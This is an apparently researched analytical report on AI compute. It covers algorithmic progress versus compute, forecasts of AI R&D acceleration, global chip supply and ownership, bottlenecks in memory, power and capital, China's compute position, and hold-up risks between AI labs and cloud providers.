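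Within those limits, the result weakens the case that better algorithms can make up for a lack of chips. A developer with a small cluster would have gained less than a hundredfold from a decade of published ideas, while the largest labs gained a factor of thousands. But the result also weakens the case that compute alone is enough, because without the Transformer a lab in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to do as well, and no lab had that much. For those two changes, at least, the idea and the compute each contributed much less without the other.

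### Why finding better methods takes compute

A method's value often depends on scale, so labs have to test at scale. A researcher comparing the LSTM and the Transformer only on the easy target would have underrated the Transformer nearly fourfold. The Chinchilla correction is a clearer example, because the old and new recipes perform almost identically over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the field took years to notice the mistake partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge.

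A fair test also takes several runs of each version, because a change to the architecture usually calls for a new learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). Most ideas fail, and because the improvements that do work overlap, a lab must also test them together.

If a lab tests ideas in trial runs that each use 1% as much compute as its final run, 900 trials use nine times as much as the final run, which is then a tenth of the total. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimated about the same share for OpenAI in 2024, though the rest of its compute also went to data generation and unreleased models. On this account, compute raises A × C both directly, through C, and indirectly, through the experiments that raise A.

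Some useful ideas take little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them could have been developed on eight H100 GPUs. This is good evidence that people can invent methods with little compute. It is weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to choose among methods, because the catalogue lists only ideas that survived. Labs also spend compute on ideas that fail and on finding out which ideas still work in a large run.

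### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues base a forecast on the idea that experiments need compute. They start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while labs' compute grew steadily.

Their model has two equations:

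Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, F is an unknown function, and E is the compute a lab uses for experiments. The second equation is standard in the economics of ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments push the growth rate up, and a larger stock of past discoveries pulls it down. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at which the two effects cancel:

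growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

So methods improve in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. Suppose that training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, and that a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

If g halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months. The formula holds even though methods account for much of the progress, because in this model improvements in methods also come from compute.

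Whitfill and colleagues could test only one part of this, the constant γ. They compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because the models in each family were built with nearly the same methods. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced parameters against training text. The relation held over about four orders of magnitude of compute but flattened somewhat at the top. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

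They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed the most because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

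The weak point is the second equation, which treats experiment compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly because it is plausible and partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out a burst of progress driven by software alone. In an appendix they add human researchers. The main result still holds if the research workforce and compute grow at similar rates, as they may have done while both depended on the same investors. It fails if a lab can add researchers without adding compute in proportion, which AI systems that do research might make possible.

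### Could AI researchers replace compute?

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. For research it reads

R = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour (human or AI), each set to 1 at today's level. The weight a measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like an oven and bakers, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

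Take equal weights (a = 0.5), hold compute fixed at 1, and give the lab 1,000 times as much research labour. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.0

If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so

R = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 31.6)² ≈ 266

The same thousandfold increase in labour doubles output in one case and multiplies it by 266 in the other. The table also shows some values in between.

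| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what labour alone can do. The ceiling also depends on compute's weight. At σ = 0.5, lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 2 to 5. R measures research effort, and if ideas get harder to find, doubling R will not double the rate of progress for long.

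There are decent reasons to expect either kind of elasticity. Many careful AI researchers could design smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, extract more from old results and write code that keeps chips busier. Jakub Pachocki, in OpenAI's post on its loss curve, accepts that deep learning depends on experiments more than mathematics does, but notes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, researchers could find them by thinking more, using the compute that labs already have. But the Chinchilla mistake was simple too, and it seems to have gone unnoticed because nobody had yet run the large experiments that would have made it obvious.

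The only attempt to estimate σ for AI labs, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found opposite results depending on how it measured compute. It fitted this kind of formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour came out as substitutes when research compute was counted in the ordinary way, but as complements when it was counted relative to the size of the leading models of the day, which roughly measures how many frontier-sized experiments a lab could run. Choosing between these measures requires a judgement about how research works. The ordinary count is right if a new method can be proven in a small model, and the relative count is right if it must be proven near the frontier. Four companies over a decade also provide few data points, and in nearly all of those years the labour was human.

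### The speed-up of 2026

More recent data come from a period when AI was doing some of the research. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published pre-training losses, which come from tests on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

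More compute probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in loss. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a fall of 0.156 from about 0.9 would take roughly 45 times as much compute in a single year. That law describes ordinary text and much smaller models, so the figure is only a rough sign that OpenAI's methods also improved.

Better methods need not have come from AI systems doing research, though. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues that the simple explanation is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used compute it had not been able to exploit before. Pachocki's account is similar, although he says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. If the backlog explanation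 is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. A few more models would help to settle this.

The curve may also be misleading. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of data for the test. Measures of the models' capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much as the loss.

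For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later speed, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR still estimates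 a doubling overall, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. That would rule out one explanation in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic had made an unusually large, one-off jump in training compute. Todd also suggests that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and was catching up, which remains possible. METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

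If that is right, it counts against the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which a lasting speedup in progress requires faster compute growth. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because Anthropic's compute kept growing very fast throughout, and METR's finding concerns the extra speed on top of a trend that compute had helped to produce.

The finding also fits very different values of σ. A simplified calculation treats the whole 1.9-fold speed-up as extra research output from extra AI labour, with equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held at its trend. If σ = 2, AI need only have tripled Anthropic's research labour, and much larger gains would follow as AI does more. If σ = 0.5, AI must have multiplied that labour about 19-fold, and Anthropic would already be close to the maximum speed-up of 2-fold.

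It would help to know how much labour AI has added. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken at face value, that would favour the lower elasticity, since 12 times the labour gives a speed-up of 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 5.0 at σ = 2. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed doesn't carry over to the whole company. The earlier *My picture of the present in AI* converts a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering into only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster AI progress, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better methods, and methods are one source of progress.

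For now, AI at Anthropic mostly assists human researchers. Chan and Huamani quote McCandlish's reply to the assessment, in which he says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The figures therefore come from a period with far less AI labour than the thousandfold case in the table, and they can't show whether a ceiling exists at higher levels of AI labour.

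METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish defends the removal, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

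## How much compute is there, who holds it, and what slows its growth?

Outsiders can learn more about the world's total supply of compute than about bottlenecks inside a single lab, because a few companies sell nearly all AI chips and most of them report their revenue. Epoch AI estimates that these companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Most public figures on the compute supply come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods would affect many of them.

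### Counting the chips

No chip company publishes a full count, so estimates start from what each company discloses. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. Google doesn't reveal how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year and has said that custom processors bring in 65% to 70% of such revenue, which would be about $8 billion. The paper then estimates how much of that $8 billion came from Google and what each TPU cost.

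Amazon's total is less certain. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that two campuses serving Anthropic have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. You et al. guess that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips, for a total of 2.5 million, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Their Huawei figure combines other analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI then estimates each owner's share of the chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It repeats the calculation with many plausible sets of inputs and reports the median.

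Some of the chips that companies have sold are not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The total has grown a great deal since then. The stock tripled during 2025, so chip companies must have sold about 13 million of the 20 million in that year alone. Sales have since gone on growing at about 2.5 times a year, which implies

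20 million + 2.5 × 13 million ≈ 53 million

by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but other evidence fits it. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, projected 100 million by December 2027. On the present trend, the world would pass that number a few months early.

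### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to xAI, and to many owners that Epoch AI can't identify.

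The labs that use the chips are mostly different companies from those that hold them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The shares are based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents running.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of running compute | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
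| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | xAI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 22% of the AI compute in operation, or 30% if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. Only xAI owned most of what it used. All five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest was used to choose posts and ads for Google's and Meta's users, run open models, or serve smaller developers and other fields such as robotics and biology. Cloud providers used perhaps another 5% of the total to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers.

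DeepMind's range is so wide because Google doesn't say how it splits its chips between the lab and its other businesses. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

OpenAI's figure is the firmest of the rented fleets because OpenAI has disclosed its capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling. For the end of 2025, this gives about 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 of the newer Blackwell generation. Such a group of 248 chips draws

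148 × 1,453 W + 100 × 2,090 W ≈ 424,000 W

and has the computing power of

148 × 1 + 100 × 2.53 = 401 H100s

This gives the 945,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt mentioned earlier, or about 1.8 million for 1.9 gigawatts. The full model gives slightly less, 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older, less efficient chips and a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers cooling as well as computing.

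Spending provides a separate check. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024 shows how this works. Anthropic was then spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year, and an H100-equivalent cost it about $1.95 an hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

The same approach gives an estimate of 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, based on reports that it spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement makes the estimates more credible.

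Anthropic's figure for 2025 is less certain. It rests on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, most of them may have arrived late in the year, or OpenAI may have been wrong. Still, a total near a million H100-equivalents is plausible, because Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 for Anthropic by December.

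### How fast supply and demand grow

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It grew much faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

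The largest single sites are growing faster. In September 2024, the largest was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's Indiana campus and Microsoft and Meta sites have each held the record since, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take it in the summer of 2026 with 1.1 million. The record is doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The electrical power of the largest site doubles more slowly, every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that computing per watt at new sites rises about 1.4-fold a year. A very large site mainly helps a lab train one big model, since chips almost anywhere can serve customers or run experiments.

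Demand for compute may be outgrowing supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China. These chips made up about 40% of global AI compute at the end of 2025.

Their calculation depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic. A model reads all the tokens of a request at once, so the chips' arithmetic speed sets the pace. It writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again. Fetching the weights takes the same time for one user as for hundreds, so providers process many requests together. Suppose a rack of 72 chips serves B users at once, each with a request of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. In the simplest version of the model, the time in milliseconds is

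time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time spent on arithmetic. In the second, 869 milliseconds is the time needed to fetch the weights 1,000 times, and 0.5 × B is the time needed to fetch the notes the model stores on each user's text. With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it takes 1.3 seconds and produces about 667,000. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

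Real systems perform worse. After adjusting the model to match 111 test runs, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of this length, but only 500 million a second for requests of 128,000 tokens. AI agents often make these longer requests because they keep rereading large amounts of code and their own earlier work.

They expected this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that AI companies process was growing about tenfold. If both rates held, demand would nearly triple relative to supply each year. Newer figures put the growth in capacity for agents somewhat higher, at 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, but that is still far below tenfold.

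The tenfold figure is a weak measure of demand, however, because it counts tokens from models of every size, and small, cheap models may account for much of the growth. Capacity in early 2026 was also enough to serve all the world's tokens with a large model if requests were short. The shortage is probably of capacity for long requests to the best models.

Companies have been behaving as though the compute shortage is real. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times, and how OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding assistant was growing quickly. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Benedict Evans argues that the shortage is temporary. He attributes it to sudden demand from one use,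 software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres to relieve it. He may be right about the longer term, but Anthropic was still paying well above its usual prices for extra capacity in the third quarter.

### Why supply doesn't grow faster

Memory looks like the tightest limit now. An AI chip needs logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins the two. TSMC makes the circuits and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. All three have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which estimates that the shortage will last until at least 2027.

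The limit was previously packaging. From late 2024 to early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's capacity for the kind of packaging that AI chips need. TSMC expanded that capacity, and by the end of 2025 the four companies' share had fallen to between 80% and 85%. By then, though, they were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Newer chips use much more of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

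Logic chips may be the next limit on compute growth. In 2024 and 2025, the four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced logic production, since phones and personal computers use the same factories. When they needed more, they could outbid the phone makers instead of waiting for a new factory. This will get harder as Rubin moves to a newer manufacturing process, where AI will take a larger share of the output.

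The concentration of this work in Taiwan is a different kind of risk. If war or an earthquake shut down TSMC's factories there, existing data centres would keep running, but most of the supply of new chips would stop, because TSMC both makes the logic chips and packages them. The damage would extend beyond American labs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's.

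#### Electricity

AI compute has been growing more than ten times as fast as the 15% a year that a Stanford course page gives as the limit for usable compute. That limit is the page's figure for growth in energy capacity, based on the view that energy is the binding constraint on AI compute. Data centres started from a small share of the grid, so their power use could grow much faster than total generation. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

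Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says in an interview summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* that power will not be a problem in the United States, because the country can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades. He expects logic and memory chips to limit compute growth by 2030.

A rough calculation suggests that power is closer to being a limit than Patel thinks. If chip companies sell 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, all as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, the chips will need about 28 gigawatts. About 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022. At that share, the American chips would need 20 gigawatts, the entire annual supply Patel estimates. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2027 and efficiency improved 1.4-fold, they would need about 36 gigawatts. Chips can be stored for a while before they need power. But if memory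 makers catch up, electricity could well become the next constraint, especially where local grids are slow to connect new sites.

#### Construction

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies have been building gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, starting from empty land. This build time delays growth more than it limits growth, because companies can work on many sites at once. The delay still makes it hard to fix a shortage quickly or to correct an overestimate of demand.

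#### Capital

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to cover the difference.

The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies with much less cash than Google or Microsoft, so capital probably is their main difficulty. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate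 obstacle for frontier labs.

Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new memory production lines and manufacturing equipment, which also suggests that memory limits them more than money does. Capital could still become the tightest limit within a few years, because maintaining the present growth rate would soon require enormous sums.

### How long the leading labs can outgrow the world

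OpenAI's fleet has been growing faster than the world's total, and Anthropic's probably has too. They can do this only by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year, while the world's total triples. Each year their share then grows by a third:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two labs' share would be 41% after 2.5 years and 84% after five. It would reach 100% in about 5.6 years, after which their compute could not grow faster than the total.

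This time is shorter on more recent figures, which put growth in the world's compute at about 2.6-fold, not threefold, in the year to November 2026. If the labs still quadruple their fleets every year, their share grows by 54% a year, doubling to 40% in about 1.6 years and reaching 100% in 3.7. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. That would be 10 to 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the compute running by then, up from 18% at the end of 2025.

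The practical limit on one lab's share of the world's compute is well below 100%. Other companies hold long contracts for much of that compute, and Google and Meta earn a lot of money from the chips that run their advertising. A lab can still bid for capacity that somebody else is using, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from xAI, but each further purchase is likely to cost more, and other large AI developers want to grow too.

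After that, either the labs' computing power grows only as fast as the world's, or the buildout has to accelerate. AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so buying four times as much computing as the year before requires about 3.1 times the spending (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would be about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of the world's present output. Nobody could finance that unless AI had already begun to make the economy grow much faster.

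Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop AI progress. Even if spending stayed flat, the world would add chips every year, and each generation would be better than the last. Labs could also keep training new models with the compute they already had. How much progress would slow depends on whether discovering better methods takes ever more compute.

### China's smaller supply

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, depending on what they include. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels or that Huawei made, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers brought in somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 raises the share to 8% or 9%. This is close to the 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs records and domestic production, which show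 where chips end up rather than who owns them. Epoch AI's 2025 study *Trends in AI supercomputers* gives 15%, but only for the large clusters in its database.

China's own production is far too small to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of American export controls, and forecast that Chinese factories would soon be able to make enough logic dies themselves.

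Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia should then have about 11 times as much usable memory and get about 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI calculates that even if China smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, Huawei's output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

Imports could increase China's computing power much faster than domestic factories could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

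Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, with about 130,000 in January 2026, but that is still about 12% of Colossus 2's total. Horinger should reach 141,000 by early 2028. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by then, so the gap between the largest Chinese and American sites is likely to widen.

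The chips at Horinger also provide less compute per watt and per dollar. The 170-megawatt site has about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, compared with 1.2 million for Nvidia's GB200. It cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $42,000 for a GB200 site by Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. China can make up for the poor efficiency with plentiful electricity, but the extra cost is harder to cover because its six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

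Still, Horinger is large enough for a serious training run. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier example, its 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, if Huawei's chips and links can sustain that rate. The shortage limits how many experiments Chinese labs can run at once and how many customers they can serve more than it limits their ability to complete a single large training run.

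People familiar with the project told reporters that DeepSeek is planning a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, which may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 (relayed in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). If it were as efficient as the Horinger site, also in Inner Mongolia, it would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is several times as many as any Chinese site has now, but fewer than the largest American sites had in early 2026.

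The longer-term outlook is less certain. In a LessWrong discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one participant sees a very serious chance that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030. By then, China might be able to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes today, while American companies might be running short of power. The United States leads because of chips and money, so China would be better placed if electricity became the tightest limit.

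## How can a cloud provider gain power over a lab?

A lab that rents its machines is most exposed to its provider after it has started using the provider's services. Before signing, it can compare offers from several cloud companies. Afterwards, its engineers write software for the provider's chips, its budget is committed to the provider's contracts, and some of its customers buy through the provider's platform. Leaving becomes expensive, so the provider can ask for more than it could have at the start, which economists call the hold-up problem.

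### The hold-up problem

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use the example of a printing press to illustrate the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost of buying and running it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500, because the owner has no better offer. The owner could lose up to $2,000 a day, even if many press owners competed for the job beforehand.

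The publisher is vulnerable too. A newspaper can't skip editions while it looks for another press, so the press owner can falsely claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs and demand more than $5,500.

Contracts offer only limited protection. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, argues that every complex contract is incomplete because people can't foresee everything. This causes problems when something unexpected happens and a lot of money is at stake. Williamson expects simple buying and selling to work well when assets are generic, so that either side could use them with somebody else. As assets become more specific to one relationship, he expects companies to bring the work in-house. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because they can wait and use a press anywhere in the country.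 A lab that rents ordinary Nvidia servers is more like the book publisher, while a lab that has built its models around one provider's own chips is more like the newspaper.

Suppose a lab runs everything on one provider's chips, and moving to another provider would cost it $2 billion in engineering and $3 billion from releasing its next models late. If another provider offers the terms the lab has now, the current provider can worsen its own terms by up to $5 billion in total, or $1 billion a year over five years, before the lab would be better off leaving. The provider can do this by raising its price, delivering capacity late, giving the newest chips to other customers first or cutting back on technical support.

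The limit depends on the market as well:

limit = cost of moving + (rival's price − present price)

If chips are short and the rival would charge $2 billion more over the same period, the limit rises to $7 billion. If the rival offers a $1 billion discount to win the lab's business, the limit falls to $4 billion.

The lab has power over the provider too. Suppose the provider built data centres specially for the lab and would lose $3 billion if the lab left, because it would have to refit them and accept a lower rent. The lab can then demand concessions worth up to $3 billion. If the lab would lose $5 billion by leaving, the provider can likewise demand up to $5 billion. Both are better off staying together under any change in terms between those limits.

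The model doesn't determine where in that range they will settle. A common simplification is to assume that they split the benefit of staying together equally. Staying saves them $8 billion in total, so each gains $4 billion, and the terms shift by $1 billion towards the provider. These figures are invented, but they can be used to compare the effects of different contract terms.

### The FTC's evidence

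The best evidence about the contracts themselves comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements, senior managers' analyses of the deals, and documents about exclusivity and privileged access. It used a power to study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The report describes the material the companies supplied until September 2024.

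The staff saw confidential documents but had to protect the companies' secrets, so they often say that "at least one" partnership has a certain term without saying which one. They studied only three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic), and some of the terms have changed since.

Partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs might make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get. They might also make it harder for the labs to change providers, and give the providers sensitive technical and business information that other companies lack.

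Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to this part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) called the concerns speculation because the study was quick and covered only five companies. This is a fair criticism of the concerns about competition, which the staff said they had not fully analysed. The contract terms are better supported, since the staff took them from the companies' own documents as well as public reports.

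### Chips and software

An AI chip needs software that turns a model's arithmetic into instructions for that chip. Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. A lab that switches chips has to rewrite its chip-specific code, and a model tuned for one design may run worse on another. In BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), the lawyer Richard Werner argues that companies can renegotiate contractual rights over time but can't negotiate away a technical dependence.

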